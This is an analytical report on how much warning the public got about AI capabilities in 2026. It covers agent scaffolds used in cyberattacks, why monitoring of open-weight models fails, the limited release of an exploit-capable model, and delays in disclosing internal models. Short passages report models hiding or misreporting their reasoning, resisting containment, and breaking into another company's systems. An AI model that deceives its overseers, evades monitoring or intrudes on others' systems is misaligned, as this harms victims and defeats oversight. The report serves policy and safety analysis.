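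The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's tools. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker ran ARTEX with a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, as the espionage group had, but in at least some sessions connected it to models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and from xAI. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude would not have covered those sessions, because their requests went to other companies' models.

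ARTEX's developer took the original off GitHub on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Nine days later, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China started using ARTEX on a much larger scale. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine of them and continued working there. As in 2025, a person set the goals and stepped in at important decisions. The attackers mostly used DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

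| Case | Organisations | Who traced the use of AI | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 affected | Anthropic | Stolen health and financial data, ransom demands |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 targeted | Anthropic | A handful of successful break-ins |
| South Korean finance, 2026 | 16 affected | CrowdStrike | About 100,000 personal records exposed |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 targeted | CrowdStrike | Nine confirmed intrusions |

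Vapor Panda's confirmed success rate was below 5%, but a low rate matters less when attempts take little effort. Attackers with a list of 30 targets would have to succeed 30% of the time to reach nine victims, while a longer list would let them reach as many at a lower rate. Scaffolds like ARTEX can therefore increase total harm without making any single attack more skilful.

CrowdStrike made its discoveries partly because the attackers were careless. In South Korea, the attacker had left folders of session records open on the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda's control server sometimes exposed its files too. Neither CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda nor the first news coverage cited confirmation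 from a government or a victim, so there is little outside evidence here as well.

The FBI published its alert on 13 November, about three months after the first known misuse. Unlike Anthropic's report, it included technical indicators that defenders could search for. By then, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI expected the real number of installations to be much higher. Copies, modified versions and a paid edition were still circulating.

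ARTEX fit the optimists' second premise, that gains appear in public, and people eventually noticed the danger. The argument still failed, because criminals started using the scaffold within weeks, while defenders took months to respond.

### Why monitoring fails with open-weight models

In 2025, Anthropic could review a record of the attackers' requests, cut off their access, and change the safeguards for every later user. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this when the model runs on an attacker's own hardware. If the developer discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can publish a safer version, but it can't remove the copies people already have.

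Anthropic could use its own records to reconstruct what the model had done. Without such records, investigators also lose their best evidence, and have to work from traces on the victims' networks or hope that the attackers leave a server unsecured.

Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that people can strip them from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. The chairs were discussing a new Zhipu model. In September 2026, an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. If that comparison is right, the period when only monitored companies could offer this level of ability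 was short.

The model used in the ARTEX attacks may have been open to monitoring. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker in South Korea probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which could in principle have kept records and blocked the account. Many people use open-weight models this way because renting access is easier than buying hardware. But a customer banned by one host can move to another or download the model, so a ban can only delay them. Anthropic's bans were stronger because nobody else could offer Claude without its permission.

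Open-weight models are also widely used for legitimate purposes, which makes misuse harder to spot. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the House investigation of the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). The companies use Chinese models for jobs such as customer service and programming because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

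Even single companies use Chinese models on a considerable scale. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb's assistant and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

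Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers and had no contracts with them, so their use of the models would not appear in any developer's sales figures. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a company can download a model once, modify it, rename it and build it into other products, whose users may never learn where the model came from.

Three companies are too few to show how many American firms use these models, and the two Republican chairs had a reason to stress the risks because they want Congress to support an American alternative. None of this was misuse. But getting these figures from firms that were operating openly took a seven-month congressional investigation, with document requests and company briefings, and nobody could get similar figures from a criminal group.

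The chairs recommend a standard for tracing where models come from and a list of the AI components in each product. Such lists would help honest companies find out which models they are running and replace them if necessary, though replacement can be slow. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system.

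## Claude Mythos Preview: a limited release to gain time

In April 2026, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered dangerously good at hacking, to repair important software. It kept everyone else out while it worked on safeguards. This was nearly the opposite of an open-weight release. The new abilities came from a new model rather than from better use of an old one, so outsiders saw them all at once, as they had with o1. This time, though, the developer tried to use its early access to the model to give defenders a head start.

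### What Anthropic announced

To break into software, an attacker usually finds a *vulnerability*, or security flaw, and then builds an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was much better at both steps than its earlier models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

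Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with a programme for defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

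*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. One test used flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other protections, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

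The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The scaffold was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code and asked it to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain serious flaws. Another copy then checked whether each finding was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

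Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed the new abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. A developer that only intends to make a model better at programming may therefore also make it better at hacking.

### Nine weeks of repairs

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, and smaller AI systems checked its use. If they detected a request related to hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to the Glasswing partners.

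Meanwhile, defenders had found far more flaws than they had fixed. Anthropic published early results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures show where the work slowed down:

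| Stage reached by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| A security firm or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check also confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. Only 14% of the 530 had a fix. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that some fixes might have gone uncounted, but also called the low number a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

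The shortage of skilled people affected checking as well as fixing. Companies testing Mythos Preview and similar models got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

Companies could fix their own code faster than open-source projects could. Over three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers.

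In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The company had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. For some findings it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, which will later let people confirm that the report existed in April, but not that it is correct.

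Nine weeks is also short by industry standards. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 90 days for a fix and another 45 for users to install it. Maintainers who heard about a flaw on 7 April could have taken until 6 July to fix it, four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

### Whether earlier models had given warning

In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's models would have seen almost no ability to build exploits until a month before the announcement. Tests of other companies' models make the jump look smaller.

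*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. An AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that retrieves secret text that it can reach only by running unauthorized code. Another agent checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

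The researchers ran the main test without the standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit, then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on. They also had the model providers' misuse filters turned off.

| Model | Solved using the intended flaw | Solved using any flaw | Solved using the intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
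| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Each of four other models | 15 or fewer | 36 or fewer | 0 |

GPT-5.4, a model with intermediate ability, was already on public sale when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Wang and colleagues did not publish the benchmark until May, and Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on many older tests, so the warning from GPT-5.4 came before anyone had published a good way to measure it. The warning was also weak, since GPT-5.4 solved only three tasks with the defences on.

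Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often concluded that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. The time limit also affected the results. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The main results therefore understate what Mythos Preview could do with more computation.

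The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the top two models, is less certain because Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions and Anthropic helped run its tests. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the Linux tasks to Mythos Preview's 12, and nearly matched it overall when the scoring counted any flaw.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In the earlier inequality, a jump of size *J* shortens the warning by *J*/*g* months. The seven-month lead is a rough estimate of that loss for the ability to build exploits.

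It was harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. In April, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing paid for far more searching than usual, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools, which made it a useful comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them might lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

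The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Governments and companies therefore had years of warning that such a model was coming, but much less warning of when it would arrive.

### Testing older models after the fact

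Several security companies used the examples Anthropic had published to test whether older public models could find the flaws Mythos Preview had found. If so, attackers could already have been using those models to look for the flaws, and keeping Mythos Preview private gave less protection than it seemed to.

AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, ran the best-known test, described in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Eight small or cheap models were given the piece of code containing one of Mythos Preview's main finds, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, but only one fully worked out the harder OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt hinted at the cause. Six of the models then checked the corrected FreeBSD code three times each and wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

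Fort next built a scaffold that could search for flaws without being given their location. In *System Over Model*, Fort explained that a cheap model read each file separately, listed possible flaws and then reviewed its own list several times. It went through about 35,000 FreeBSD files in ten hours and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. The team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found real, unfixed bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. This scan and the team's other experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

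Another company, Semgrep, got the opposite result. It ran public models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in Claude Code and pointed them to the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None found either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester. But Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports finding both flaws with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a scaffold that split the code into chunks, though its results across all the examples were mixed.

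The scaffold probably explains much of the disagreement. If Semgrep had run the only test, people might have missed this elicitation gap and concluded that the models, which were already on sale, couldn't find the flaws.

A successful retest shows that a model available earlier could recognise a flaw, but not that anyone would have found it without Anthropic's help. The testers knew the flaw was there and could keep adjusting their scaffold until the model detected it. Someone searching new code also has to sort real flaws from false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of FreeBSD's 35,000 files, it would produce 350 false reports.

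The examples were also not a random sample, because Anthropic could describe only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which in April were fewer than 1% of the total. AISLE's new FreeBSD bugs are better evidence because nobody had told the model where to find them, but their severity was still uncertain.

AISLE also did not test whether the older models could build working exploits. Fort asked them to explain how they would attack FreeBSD and got plausible plans, but he did not try any of them. He accepted that Mythos Preview seemed to stand out in exploitation.

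The retests and Epoch AI's review suggest that there was an overhang in finding flaws, while much of the ability to exploit them was new. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, and that many software projects could probably find hundreds just by running a public model. Defenders could therefore have started looking months earlier, which fits poorly with the optimists' premise that someone notices an overhang.

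### The case for a head start

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. Anthropic instead gave one powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few users first.

Carlini and colleagues argued that better security tools usually help defenders in the end. People once worried that attackers would benefit from *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard way to make software safer. The danger is in the transition, because attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a fix and get people to install it. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted this reasoning in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

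A limited release cuts the partners' delay in noticing, *d*, to almost nothing and lets them start work before attackers have the same tool. It succeeds if they finish before someone else offers a similar model without effective safeguards.

Everyone outside Project Glasswing has to wait for access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Fort argued that hiding such tools does not make software safer, and that the people who maintain the software should have them.

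Outsiders did benefit when a partner repaired software they used, but only if they installed the update. Updates can also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build an exploit from little more than the public record of a flaw and the code change that fixed it. Once attackers had similar models, they could quickly turn each of the partners' fixes into a way of breaking into systems that had not yet been updated. The repairs could therefore put outsiders who were slow to update at greater risk.

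Fort's objection is strongest for finding flaws, since cheap public models could already do much of that work. It is weaker for exploiting them, because giving every maintainer access would also have given it to many attackers.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier made a different objection, that one company should not control decisions about releasing such models. He expected regulation eventually and wanted more openness in the meantime. He is an adviser to AISLE, according to the security tester's essay.

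Anthropic's own statements partly support his point. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 and called its new safeguards robust enough. It had some evidence for this, since outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests, and had not found one. But AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Outsiders had little way to judge what had changed in that week.

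On 12 June, the US government overruled the company by imposing export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could also find the flaws that Amazon's report described. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

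### When comparable models arrived

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but some came close much sooner.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Later in April | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | Selected users |
| By May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
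| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards (suspended from 12 June to 1 July) |
| Late June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A limited group, at the US government's request |
| By September | Zhipu's new open-weight model | Anyone |

GPT-5.5 solved about three-quarters as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview, but only with OpenAI's filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the model made no progress towards an exploit. OpenAI could also monitor how customers used the model. The public release of GPT-5.5 therefore did not give attackers unrestricted use of its capabilities.

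By the end of June, a range of security tools rivalled Mythos at finding and exploiting serious flaws, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). One of its examples was AISLE, which had found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl. This is good evidence about the tools' ability to find flaws, but little evidence about their ability to exploit them.

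Zhipu's model did more to end the head start, because it was open-weight. If the American developer who compared it with Mythos Preview in September was right, the defenders' head start lasted about five months. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend.

Five months was enough for a partner that could repair and update its own systems. It was also just enough for an open-source flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, since the full 135 days allowed for fixing it and installing the fix would have ended on 20 August. But on 22 May, Anthropic had still not reported 827 confirmed serious flaws to maintainers. Many maintainers would fix theirs much faster than the policy required, but users would have remained exposed until at least October to any flaw that needed the full 135 days.

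## Unreleased research models in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview even though it withheld the model from most people. Developers also run unreleased research models, and they decide whether outsiders hear about them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used such models to solve famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. The companies dated several of these discoveries, so we can measure how long they waited to disclose them. In October, they waited eight to ten days. But OpenAI took about nine months to publish the training figures that showed how fast its models were improving.

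### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that describes the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on one line. By 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

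Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told the model to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped because the model had doubted that it could make progress.

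A tester who stopped after the 650 ideas would have recorded a failure. Sumner got the model to succeed by using Claude Code, which is available to anyone, and prompts that took no mathematical skill to write. Outsiders lacked only the model, so eliciting a capability from an unreleased model can be easy for a developer's staff and impossible for everyone else.

Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November, 102 days later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had produced with an unreleased Claude model. The August result was a public warning that such models could do new mathematics, but few readers would have guessed from it how soon the proof would come.

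### Ten days from discovery to publication

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that no algorithm could avoid this exponential growth.

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude research model found the core of an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(*n*) time, where *n* is the number of variables. The model produced 14 million tokens and had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a similar algorithm the same day. In both algorithms, the exponent of the running time grows in proportion to *n*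 log log *n* / √(log *n*) instead of *n*. Even with 2⁶⁴ variables, that only multiplies the exponent by about 6/8 (with logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant), so the discovery matters for theory but probably has no practical use.

Both companies announced their results on 26 October. Anthropic's paper is timestamped 05:12 on 27 October in universal time, which was still the evening of the 26th in California. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models had proved it on 18 October.

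OpenAI seems to have spent most of the delay explaining its results. According to Novaknown, *Science* reported that the first version of OpenAI's 3-SAT proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team took ten days to rewrite it. OpenAI also asked outside experts how it should release each result.

The ten days run from when a model found the algorithm, however, not from when the company first had a model that could find it, which is earlier and harder to date. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in staff messages, according to a Chinese account of the company's own description, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Some results probably also went unpublished for more than ten days, because OpenAI published many of them together. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counted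 722 papers in a single release.

### Nine months for the training figures

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text after its main training run and before any later training. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

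On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. OpenAI had tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

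Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of the 13 models in the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the models' losses by release date, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, nine months of the recent decline would have taken more than five years.

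| What happened inside the company | When it happened | When the public could see it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found a faster 3-SAT algorithm | 16 October | 26 October | 10 days |
| An OpenAI model found one too | 16 October | 26 October | 10 days |
| OpenAI's models proved local smoothing | 18 October | 26 October | 8 days |
| OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster | About February | 22 November | About 9 months |

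The February date is approximate because it comes from a fitted line. It is also based on OpenAI's model release dates, and staff would have seen the losses earlier, during training. The nine months are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

The record may also contain errors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the score. This change came well before 2026, so it wouldn't by itself explain the break.

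### What outsiders could have worked out

Some people thought the acceleration reflected a backlog of earlier research. gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that around March 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders also widely believed that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its main training runs during those two years. On this view, the company fixed a known problem, applied the ideas it had saved up and used computing power it already had. The losses would then fall quickly for a while even if AI had not sped up the research.

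That explanation fits the timing well, but a reader who believed Brockman in March could not tell whether two years of research meant a slight improvement or a seven-fold change in the rate. Executives often describe their next model as a breakthrough, so his remark was weak evidence until OpenAI published the numbers.

Public test scores would not have settled the matter either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In 2026, the losses of OpenAI's models, which measure error in predicting text, broke from their earlier trend, but the ECI did not. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without an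 equal rise in its test scores.

Outsiders did better with Anthropic. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate since October 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that dates from 2024, argued that the public ECI scores alone showed a roughly twofold speed-up in late 2025. OpenAI's models had sped up by about as much in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The author suspects that Anthropic's later speed-up had the same cause.

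Publishing the loss record earlier would have helped with the 2026 acceleration, but not with every kind of acceleration. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability scale, though both have a loss near 0.904. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the later model o3 a score of 149, with roughly the same loss. OpenAI produced these gains with reinforcement learning after the main training run. Someone who tracked only the loss in 2024 would have had no warning of o1.

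Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and noted that developers rarely share such figures. But Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own code, so nobody can compare the two curves directly. He also warned that if developers agreed to limit the loss alone, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

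Even with a perfect record of the loss, people could not reliably predict a model's abilities. OpenAI's models started solving open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76, and Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects another change between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what it will be. At the recent rate, the loss would take about five to six months to fall from 0.76 to that range, compared with roughly three years at the rate before 2026. Outsiders who did not know that the rate had changed would have badly overestimated the time they had to prepare.

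### The debate over keeping models internal

OpenAI and Anthropic may release less in future. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Researchers have struggled to contain or control these models in tests, and the models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it.

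Employees disagree about what to do. Some expect to find technical solutions, and some want to stop training new models. Others would keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. Several also fear that executives will put profit first. The accounts are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many employees hold each view.

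OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the main training run of one recent model to improve security.

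Keeping models internal would remove most of what the optimists rely on. Users could not discover a model's abilities step by step without access to it. The private lead, *L*, would also keep growing for as long as the developer improved its models without describing them. In the invented example from the first section, steady public growth gave six months of warning, before subtracting any delay in noticing, so a private lead of six months would eliminate that warning.

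### Secrecy and warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that companies should not develop AGI in secret. He expects a company with a model that can speed up AI research to use it on its own research first. If the company says nothing, only its staff, and perhaps only a few of them, will know how capable the model is. Everyone else will judge by older models just when the new ones are improving fastest. Fewer experts will look for dangerous flaws, and a small group will make decisions that affect everybody.

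Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their most important internal measurements, let employees talk about how they use the models, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access. The usual defence of secrecy is that an announcement would make rivals speed up. Kokotajlo once believed this but came to think that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, and compares this to the Manhattan Project, which the US government hid from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

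Critics replied that this would help competitors. A published measurement can show them which line of research is promising or help them raise money, and they can train their own models on the output of a better one. A company with a smaller lead might feel less able to spend time on safety. Kokotajlo's case also depends on somebody using the information, because publication would still help competitors if governments ignored it.

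The events of 2026 support him on at least two points. OpenAI and Anthropic found the 3-SAT algorithm on the same day, so neither had much of a lead over the other on that problem, although both were far ahead of what the public could use. One coincidence is weak evidence about the lead in general. The reaction to OpenAI's loss record is stronger evidence. If gw is right, people who followed the industry already knew roughly what had happened, but the wider discussion began only after OpenAI published figures that others could not dismiss as hype.

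The proofs are the best evidence on the other side, because companies with powerful private models announced them within days and so revealed roughly what the models could do. But a famous proof brings prestige, does no harm and reveals little to competitors about how to train the model that found it. A company whose model broke a widely used form of encryption would face very different incentives. We also can't count the discoveries that companies have kept to themselves, so the short delays for published proofs may be poor evidence of how quickly companies would disclose dangerous abilities.

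Keeping a model internal limits misuse by outsiders. A criminal group cannot build a scaffold around a model it cannot access, and a developer can watch its own staff more closely than millions of customers. This protection fails if someone steals the model, if an employee misuses it or if the model itself causes the harm. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after people at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before outsiders knew.

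A developer can restrict access to a model and still describe its abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If developers did the same for unreleased models, outsiders could get more warning than they would from a released model, because they would hear about a dangerous ability before criminals could use it. If the developer stays silent, outsiders may first learn of the ability from an accident, a theft or a rival's release.

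### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly covering developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from that internal use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if, broadly, one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

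In the European Union, the AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

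| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | How soon | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No |
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | The same office, or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027 |
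| SB 53, new models | The model's intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of its risk assessments | The public | By the time others can use the model | Yes |
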